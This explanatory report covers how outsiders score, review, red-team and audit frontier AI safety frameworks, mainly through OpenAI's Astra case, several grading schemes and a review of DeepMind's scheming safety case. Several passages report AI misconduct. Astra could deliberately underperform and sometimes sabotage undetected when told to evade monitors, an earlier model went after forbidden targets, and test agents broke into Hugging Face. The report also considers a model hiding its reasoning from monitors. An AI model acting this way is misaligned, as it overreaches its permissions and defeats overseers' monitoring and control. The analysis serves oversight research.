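# Testing AI governance frameworks: expert review, red-teaming and independent evaluation

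## What an AI governance framework claims and how outsiders test it

An AI governance framework is a written set of rules or commitments for managing the risks of AI. A company may write its own, several companies may sign a shared one, or a government may pass one into law. Many come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable at the time. A frontier developer's own framework for severe risks is called a safety framework, though company names for it vary: Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

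Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the protections each level required, and the company committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar protocols, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the model-testing organisation METR. California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. The wording a company chooses therefore now has legal weight, at least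 in principle, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and METR found nine elements that recur in them. All twelve describe protections for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the document. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run a stolen model. Nine set thresholds, meaning levels of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated action. Nine say how often the company will test, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full capability during testing. That last gap matters, since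 a threshold does little if the test is too weak to show that a model has crossed it. (Anthropic has substantially rewritten its policy since that count.)

### One commitment taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a typical commitment limited to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical.

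A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

To find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs. If the results leave doubt, it can order "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to treat its performance as a lower bound on its capabilities. The finding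 is a judgment based on all the evidence, not just the scores.

A model that crosses a threshold requires safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent it from causing harm, such as refusal training, filtering and limits on who gets access. Adequate safeguards must be in place before release at the High threshold, and also during development at Critical. In the cybersecurity entry, OpenAI also commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

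The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the test results and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers take part "when available and feasible", and the advisory group may ask for independent opinions.

The group also reads a report that lists each route to severe harm, the safeguards on that route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for frontier models usually rest on one of three claims: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the controls would hold even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm. OpenAI has since adopted the term and lists safety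 cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic's policy calls for risk reports, published assessments of its models' risks and the evidence for them.

The cybersecurity commitment came into use in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model.

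The evidence for that conclusion shows how much judgment a threshold can require. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, says that some of those flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from newer flaws. Its experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release. In separate tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the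 seven hardest challenges. Two competent reviewers could probably disagree about whether these results amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI took the more cautious reading.

### Adequacy, adherence and effect

Outsiders can ask three separate questions about a commitment like this one: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (adequacy), whether the company follows it (adherence), and whether the measures reduce harm once in place (effect).

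On adequacy, the 2025 text has a gap that Astra exposed. It requires safeguards that meet a Critical standard but doesn't define that standard, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra had possibly reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as a future plan. Read literally, the 2025 text lifts the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which is easier than building and testing them. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so when the halt lifts depends on which passage governs.

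Where the threshold is set also matters. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models involved did not include Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, so the halt would not have applied to them even if the company had fully kept its word.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework is harder to judge than the headlines suggested. On 7 August, the company said it was pausing the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Work that met them continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the response more broadly, reporting that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) places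 that pause after the Hugging Face break-in, so it cannot be attributed to the threshold alone. The company held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

The framework's wording can be read either way on whether this amounts to halting further development. Continuing compliant work fits the text if the stricter controls count as the missing Critical standard, but not if that standard had to appear in an updated framework first. The account of which work stopped, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

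One of the new safeguards was automated monitoring, which reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and can alert staff who stop the work. OpenAI says the monitoring was in place for all internal use of Astra with tools. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Other results were more favourable. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish reliability elsewhere, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. All these results describe behaviour in tests and don't measure how much harm the safeguards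 prevent in the world.

Any combination of the three answers is therefore possible. If OpenAI had said nothing on 7 August and kept every Astra run going, the text of its framework would have been no weaker and would have earned the same marks from anyone scoring it. If the company installed every monitor that its rules require, but the model learned to keep incriminating content out of its written reasoning, the company would be adhering fully to its framework while the monitors caught nothing.

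### Peer review, red teaming and audit

Peer review, red teaming and audit differ mainly in what the reviewer gets to work with. In peer review, experts receive a document they did not write, such as a framework, safety case or risk report, and critically examine its claims, methods and evidence. In red teaming, people receive a system, safeguard or rule and look for weaknesses by trying to make it fail. In an audit, the reviewer receives a standard and access to the organisation, and verifies whether the organisation's claims and conduct match the standard. The definition of auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information", such as model internals, governance records and interviews with staff.

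In Astra's case, a peer reviewer might ask whether OpenAI's second test, built from 20 recent flaws in a single piece of browser software, is good evidence about critical systems in general. A red teamer would use prompts to try to get the released model to write an attack. An auditor would ask for the August computing logs and the advisory group's written reasoning, and compare both with the framework.

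People use "red teaming" to describe very different exercises. The term comes from war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century used red pieces for the enemy, and in Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, the red team represented the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace this history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that the practice began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, but that in AI it has narrowed to looking for flaws in finished models. They want red teams to examine a system's whole life, including its governance, from the decision to build it through to its retirement.

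A red team that attacks a governance framework looks for weaknesses in the text and the organisation behind it. It tries to find ways the company could comply with every sentence and still cause the harm the framework is meant to prevent, or ways someone could lawfully suspend a rule. When the target is a model instead, the team typically writes prompts and succeeds if the model produces something it should have refused. The developer then responds with more training or a better filter.

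Such a search could examine a clause in OpenAI's framework that lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. A red team would ask who checks that confirmation, and what happens if several companies adopt the same clause and each cites another to justify lowering its requirements. Testing a model with adversarial prompts would not reveal this problem, and a model that resisted every prompt would not fix it. Conversely, a framework in which no one can find a gap may still rely on a filter that a patient user with little expertise can get around.

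### Insiders, paid outsiders and outsiders with no tie

A reviewer's position affects both what they can see and how far others should believe them. The developer's own staff see the most, but they work for the organisation whose product they may have to delay, which is why Brundage and colleagues compare self-assessment to companies "grading their own homework". Insiders' reports still shouldn't be dismissed. OpenAI itself disclosed that Astra could evade its monitors, and the company's own experts supplied the most alarming evidence of what the model could do.

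An outsider paid by the developer still depends on it for fees, access and perhaps the next contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who see non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. Some companies have begun to give up some of this control. Under an April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, can ask for an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewers needs the Trust's approval.

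Outsiders with no tie to the developer can choose their own questions and publish whatever they find, but they have less access to the company. Stelling and colleagues could assess twelve frameworks without any company's permission because the documents were public, though they acknowledge that written commitments may not match what a company does. Independent reviewers with inside access would be best, and these are rare because the developer decides who gets access.

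Reviewers' methods are also better suited to some of the three questions than to others. Experiments on reviewers are a special case because they measure how well reviewers detect problems, which affects how much the other kinds of evidence can be trusted.

| Kind of evidence | Adequacy | Adherence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document scoring | In part: which commitments the text contains, and how specific they are | No | No |
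| Expert review of safety arguments | Yes, if the reviewers see the evidence as well as the conclusions | In part, if they see internal records | In part: how good the developer's evidence is |
| Loophole analysis | Yes: ways to comply and still cause harm | No, though it shows where to look | No |
| Red teaming of safeguards | In part: whether the required safeguards could be enough | In part: a promised safeguard may turn out to be missing | In part: whether safeguards hold under test conditions |
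| Experiments on reviewers | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Field observation | In part: incidents expose gaps in the rules | Yes, where conduct is visible | Yes, though other causes are hard to rule out |

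## Scoring frameworks against written criteria

The cheapest way to test a governance framework is to compare it with a list of what a good one should contain. A scorer chooses the criteria, describes weak and strong performance on each, decides how much each counts, finds the relevant passages and combines the results into a grade. Every step involves a choice, and different choices have led to different rankings of the same companies.

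### A rubric with seven criteria

When only four companies had published a safety framework, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) set out a way to score such frameworks against written criteria. An earlier proposal had listed nine criteria, and the rubric added a grading scale.

Two of the rubric's seven criteria, credibility and robustness, concern a framework's adequacy, which the rubric terms "effectiveness". Credibility is how well evidence supports the framework's main choices, and robustness is how well the framework would cope with surprises and failed safeguards. Three more criteria concern adherence. They cover whether the company can feasibly do what it promises, whether it has assigned responsibility and set up incentives and monitoring to secure compliance, and whether the responsible staff have enough resources and independence. The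 last two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders can check any of this.

Each criterion has two to four indicators, for a total of 21. For robustness, graders look for safety margins, overlapping methods, stress tests and regular revision. They then grade each criterion from A to F. An A means further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes. An F means almost every part needs work.

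Evaluators can apply the rubric in three ways. In a survey, independent experts (preferably more than 20) each submit grades, which the organisers average. In a Delphi study, the experts grade, read anonymised summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades, though they may defer to the most prominent person in the room. In an audit, the graders also see confidential documents and interview staff. Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for assessing four of the seven criteria (credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment). For example, a grader who has only the framework's text can do little more than guess whether a safety team is protected from the product team.

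They advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would be worthless, yet its average would fall between a B- and a B. In a footnote they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, so that one very low score pulls down the total. Their formula also multiplies each score by a weight, but this changes every company's total by the same factor and so cannot affect the ranking. The weights could change the ranking only if they were used as exponents.

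Alaga and colleagues illustrated the rubric with five hypothetical frameworks and left the grading of real ones to others.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with smaller steps at the ends to distinguish silence from a bare mention. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may". The criteria are grouped into four dimensions that count equally, but criteria within a dimension carry different weights.

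One criterion is whether the company has described, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for listing the outcomes it must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams run at scale. xAI got 50% because it named a figure for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Another criterion is whether the company has set a risk tolerance that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not state an acceptable probability.

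| Company | Overall | Governance | Risk treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
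| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Some gaps are nearly universal. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for risks nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something it should refuse). The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

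Companies did better on criteria where they could borrow from ordinary corporate practice. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, which fill nearly three pages and name specific encryption standards.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an aspirational standard, based on industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A low score such as 34% measures how far a company is from that standard, not how much of the risk it has dealt with.

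### The peer ceiling

The "peer ceiling" is an estimate of what might be achievable now. It is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company has written for each criterion. Suppose there are two equally weighted criteria, and one company scores 50 and 10 while another scores 20 and 60. Their averages are 30 and 40, but the peer ceiling is 55, the average of the best score on each criterion (50 and 60).

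For the twelve real frameworks, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. (The paper's summary gives 51%, apparently because it uses OpenAI's score of 28% as the ceiling for analysis and evaluation. Meta scored higher than OpenAI on at least one criterion there, so the ceiling must be above 28%, and the detailed results put it at 39%.) Governance has the highest ceiling, 75%, but a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them, whereas the methods needed for analysis and evaluation may not exist.

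The ceiling helps rebut the claim that a stronger commitment is impractical, since some company has already made it. But it probably overstates what one company could do. Taking the highest of twelve scores also picks up any score that was too generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as frontier companies. Such a company may find strict promises easy to make because it doesn't expect to build a model that would trigger them.

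A further difficulty is that SaferAI, the scorers' own organisation, helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. G42 has the highest scores for a management risk committee and for external audit, 90% on each, so its framework helps to set the ceiling for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's contribution, and G42's text may well deserve its marks.

### Grades from a panel

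The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the text of frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

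Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so each reviewer decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Overall, previous edition | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
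|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not included | F |

The weakest domain was existential safety, meaning plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+. Reviewers also found that no company had tested whether the flagship models under review make people better at causing harm, using experiments known as human uplift trials. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no published safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still got a D- in that domain, partly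 because reviewers gave some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

### What a change of grade can show

The index appears twice a year, so its editions can be compared. Anthropic had the best score in every domain of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and led in five of six domains in 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These shifts do not necessarily reflect changes in how safely the companies behave.

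The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both in the domain for current harms. One new reviewer joined the panel. Reviewers received a new background summary of American state laws, which may have raised their expectations. For the first time since the first edition, xAI didn't answer the survey, so reviewers had less information about the company whose rank fell furthest.

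OpenAI's drop from C+ to C shows how small a change can lower a letter grade. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer marking OpenAI a full letter lower in one domain would have reduced the overall score by 1/42, or about 0.024, more than the shortfall. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so one reviewer's grade could have counted for more. The decline may be real, but the letter grades alone aren't enough to tell it from one reviewer's change of mind.

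xAI's fall is harder to put down to a single reviewer. Going from a D, which starts at 1.0, to 0.65 would take about fifteen changes of that size. That still leaves open how much of it was due to worse conduct, how much to the new indicator on incidents and how much to the unanswered survey.

Outsiders can't settle such questions because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank, but it hides how far they disagreed and whether the new member was unusually strict. No one can recalculate the 2026 results using only the 35 older indicators either, because reviewers graded whole domains. The published letter grades also don't show OpenAI's new lead in risk assessment, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+.

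The broad pattern is safer to rely on. The same three companies led both editions, and no company scored above a C+ in either. Five of the six domains kept the same indicators, so comparing editions within those domains is somewhat more reliable than comparing overall grades.

### Commitments that became weaker

Comparing two versions of the same document is a more direct way to detect change. Stelling and colleagues could do this for xAI and Google DeepMind because both companies revised their frameworks during the assessment.

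In February 2025 xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency to "we may notify". The final version left out specific capability thresholds that an earlier draft had contained, and xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests.

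Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version of its framework dropped the number and referred to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it now allowed the company to weigh its risks against those competitors already posed when deciding on a release. Neither company clearly justified its changes. Their practices may have stayed the same or even improved, but the vaguer commitments make it harder for outsiders to hold them to account.

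Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

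Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but it judged that this would go against the spirit of the policy. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes a roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and risk reports every three to six months, with external review in certain circumstances.

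According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much. In Anthropic's defence, it had already warned in the earlier policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same capabilities. Publishing its reasons for the change also lets others dispute them. But the reasons don't restore the protection that the old promise offered. If unilateral safeguards are infeasible at the most dangerous capability levels, that is at least as strong an argument for stopping before reaching those levels as for dropping the pause.

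The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's pledge is better described as weakened, because its 2025 framework still contains a commitment to halt. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms.

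Scores are a poor way to detect that a company has dropped an important commitment. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's older policy 34%, and its commitment to halt was only one of 65 criteria, on which it scored 50%. The newer policy lacks that commitment but could score about the same if it got credit for its risk reports and external review. The institute's panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for safety frameworks, even though one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The rubric by Alaga and colleagues gives frameworks credit for regular revision, although companies can also use revisions to remove commitments.

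### Scoring national regulation

Laws are harder to score than company policies because a country's rules are spread over many documents. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) therefore proposes scoring everything official in force or adopted on a stated date, including statutes, guidance, budgets and regulators' mandates. This prevents an evaluator from scoring only the most flattering law.

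The 25 criteria fall into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of affected people, and social and economic benefit. Evaluators score the sub-criteria from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cite the provision behind each score. Each category counts for 20% of the total by default. Because the categories contain different numbers of criteria, individual criteria have different weights. Privacy is one of four in its category and counts for 5%, while enforceability is one of six and counts for 3.3%.

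If the search leaves it unclear whether a provision exists, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. For example, if a criterion has three equally weighted parts and two score 5 and 3 but the third can't be determined, the criterion scores 4. Treating the third part as absent would give 3. Excluding unclear items avoids penalising a country for untranslated documents, but it could inflate the score of a government that publishes only its better rules. Evaluators must therefore report what share of the items they could score.

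The framework is still a proposal. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the policies of seven countries and the European Union but score only one sub-criterion, legal force, and only for named AI-specific instruments. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act get a 5 because they are binding, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gets a 2 because it is voluntary guidance. They stress that the Singaporean document may still describe good practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute. Nobody yet knows whether independent evaluators would agree on the other scores.

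### How much weight a score can bear

The most obvious limitation of these scores is that companies may not do what they write. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Scores can also be too low, because a careful company may publish little. Stelling and colleagues accept both points, but argue that companies ought to document the practices they look for publicly. A low score therefore means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Studies of compliance are needed to check whether companies keep their promises.

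The panel method uses more evidence of conduct, including lawsuits and the treatment of whistleblowers. But the Future of Life Institute can't verify most company statements either, and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

A commitment can also score well without being useful. A company would score well for defining a threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's older policy earned 75% for external review, although it limited the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Judging the quality of a process requires internal documents and test data.

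The order of the companies near the top also depends on how the dimensions are weighted, although the scores would be low under any reasonable weighting. In Stelling and colleagues' results, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33% when the four dimensions count equally. If governance counted for half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. Without governance, G42 would fall from third to fifth.

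The choice of evidence also matters. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a website that also counted research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They measured different things, so neither assessment alone can establish which AI company is safest.

Scorers also have their own positions. One of the institute's indicators gives companies credit for answering its survey, and another for endorsing a contested call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. One panel member runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the index grades companies partly on their response to such regulation. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but losing marks for opposing a bill does not show that a company's models are dangerous.

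The two sets of grades are also not fully independent. The institute's own panel did its grading, but for the safety frameworks domain it used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence. If the criteria leave out something important, neither set of grades is likely to reflect it.

The more successful a scoring scheme becomes, the greater the risk that companies write their frameworks to fit the rubric. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for each of the 780 scores, and these suggestions are as useful to a company that wants a better grade as to one that wants to manage risk better. For example, adding a numerical limit on jailbreaks would immediately raise a company's score, whether or not its safeguards could meet that limit. Any published scoring scheme has the same problem, including the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what companies disclose.

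One reply is that specific promises now carry legal risk. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that writes a firm commitment in order to score better can be fined for breaking it. This may discourage empty promises, but it also gives companies a reason to write vaguely and accept a lower grade. Stelling and colleagues respond that accountability consists of this kind of legal exposure.

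Their best reply to the charge of subjectivity is that they published their reasoning for every score. In over 100,000 words, they quote the passages they relied on, explain why each did or didn't meet the criterion, and describe what would have earned a higher score. Someone who thinks Google DeepMind deserved 50% rather than 10% for its risk tolerance can read the quotation, change the score and recalculate the total. The institute publishes its evidence and excerpts from reviewers' comments, but not the individual grades readers would need to do the same.

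Publishing the reasoning behind a score lets others challenge it, but does not show that they would have given the same score. At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion first, and others then reviewed the scores until few disagreements remained, so there were no separate sets of scores to compare. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that evaluators score independently, calculate how far they agree before any discussion, and keep the original scores on record. This would add little to the cost of a scoring project and would show which differences between companies are larger than the differences between scorers.

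## Expert review of developers' safety arguments

A developer's framework can score well even if a particular model isn't safe enough to release. To judge the model, experts have to read the developer's safety case or risk report for it and check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Some reviewers have had only the published text, while others have had unredacted drafts, internal documents and answers from staff.

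### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report laid out like an academic paper and a system card on the model's risks. In *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) set out to give these documents a journal-style peer review. They downloaded the report on 22 March 2023 and collected comments from 12 reviewers in six countries, in fields including language processing, law, bioethics and public health. Each reviewer read the report independently and was given a list of criteria to consider, but could comment on anything. The team then grouped all the comments by topic, and every reviewer checked the result.

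The reviewers praised OpenAI's extensive testing and system card, but most of their criticisms were about what the company had left out. OpenAI had not described its training data, citing safety and competition. It also had not described the people whose ratings had shaped the model's answers. Without this information, outsiders couldn't judge what biases the model had picked up. OpenAI also gave users little indication of how confident the model was in a given answer, which the reviewers found especially troubling in medicine. The source files of early drafts showed that OpenAI had heavily cut the material on toxic content.

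Reviewers in this position can see that evidence is missing, but they can't tell whether it would have been reassuring. They also have little leverage, because OpenAI had already published its report and didn't have to reply to the reviewers, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors respond to criticism. The review appeared on 18 January 2024, ten months after GPT-4's release, so its recommendations could only help with later models. Schools, banks, governments and hospitals were already adopting applications built on GPT-4.

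### Google DeepMind's safety case

The GPT-4 report consisted mostly of test results. A safety case gives reviewers more to examine, because the developer must explain how the results are meant to support the conclusion. In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

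*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or four person-months in total. They worked from public documents and had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering that Robin Bloomfield helped develop.

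DeepMind's argument has two premises. One is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. The other is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument is:

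- H requires both S and A.
- The model lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to show that a premise is false, that it is poorly supported, or that its terms are unclear. Barrett and colleagues tried all three.

In the diagram of its safety case, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Much of the accompanying text covered only harm through scheming, and the abstract used the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind didn't define severe harm, and in another paper its researchers had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers therefore defined it as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than a hundred people or causes thousands of casualties. They also couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used the safety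 case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

The reviewers had to construct their own description of the system because DeepMind had published none detailed enough to settle what the safety case covered. "The model" could mean the language model alone or also its tools, memory and surrounding software. DeepMind said that the case covered internal deployment, which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This difference matters because a model that helps one laboratory with its research code has far fewer ways to do damage than one that can change Android or Chrome.

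**Tracing paths to harm.** The team brainstormed ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. A model might do the damage itself, or the model, or staff who relied on it too much, might first weaken the company's safety checks in a way that a later model could exploit. This exercise helped the reviewers decide how much evidence to demand. They concluded that the safety case needed to be as rigorous as other safety-critical engineering, because the harm could be severe, the model might have wide access, and people might not be able to intervene in time.

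Reviewers can test a safety argument by looking for counter-examples. To support its first premise, DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But on 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update went out through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it even though nobody was trying to hide anything. A misaligned model with access to such a channel might likewise cause severe harm with a single change that nobody catches.

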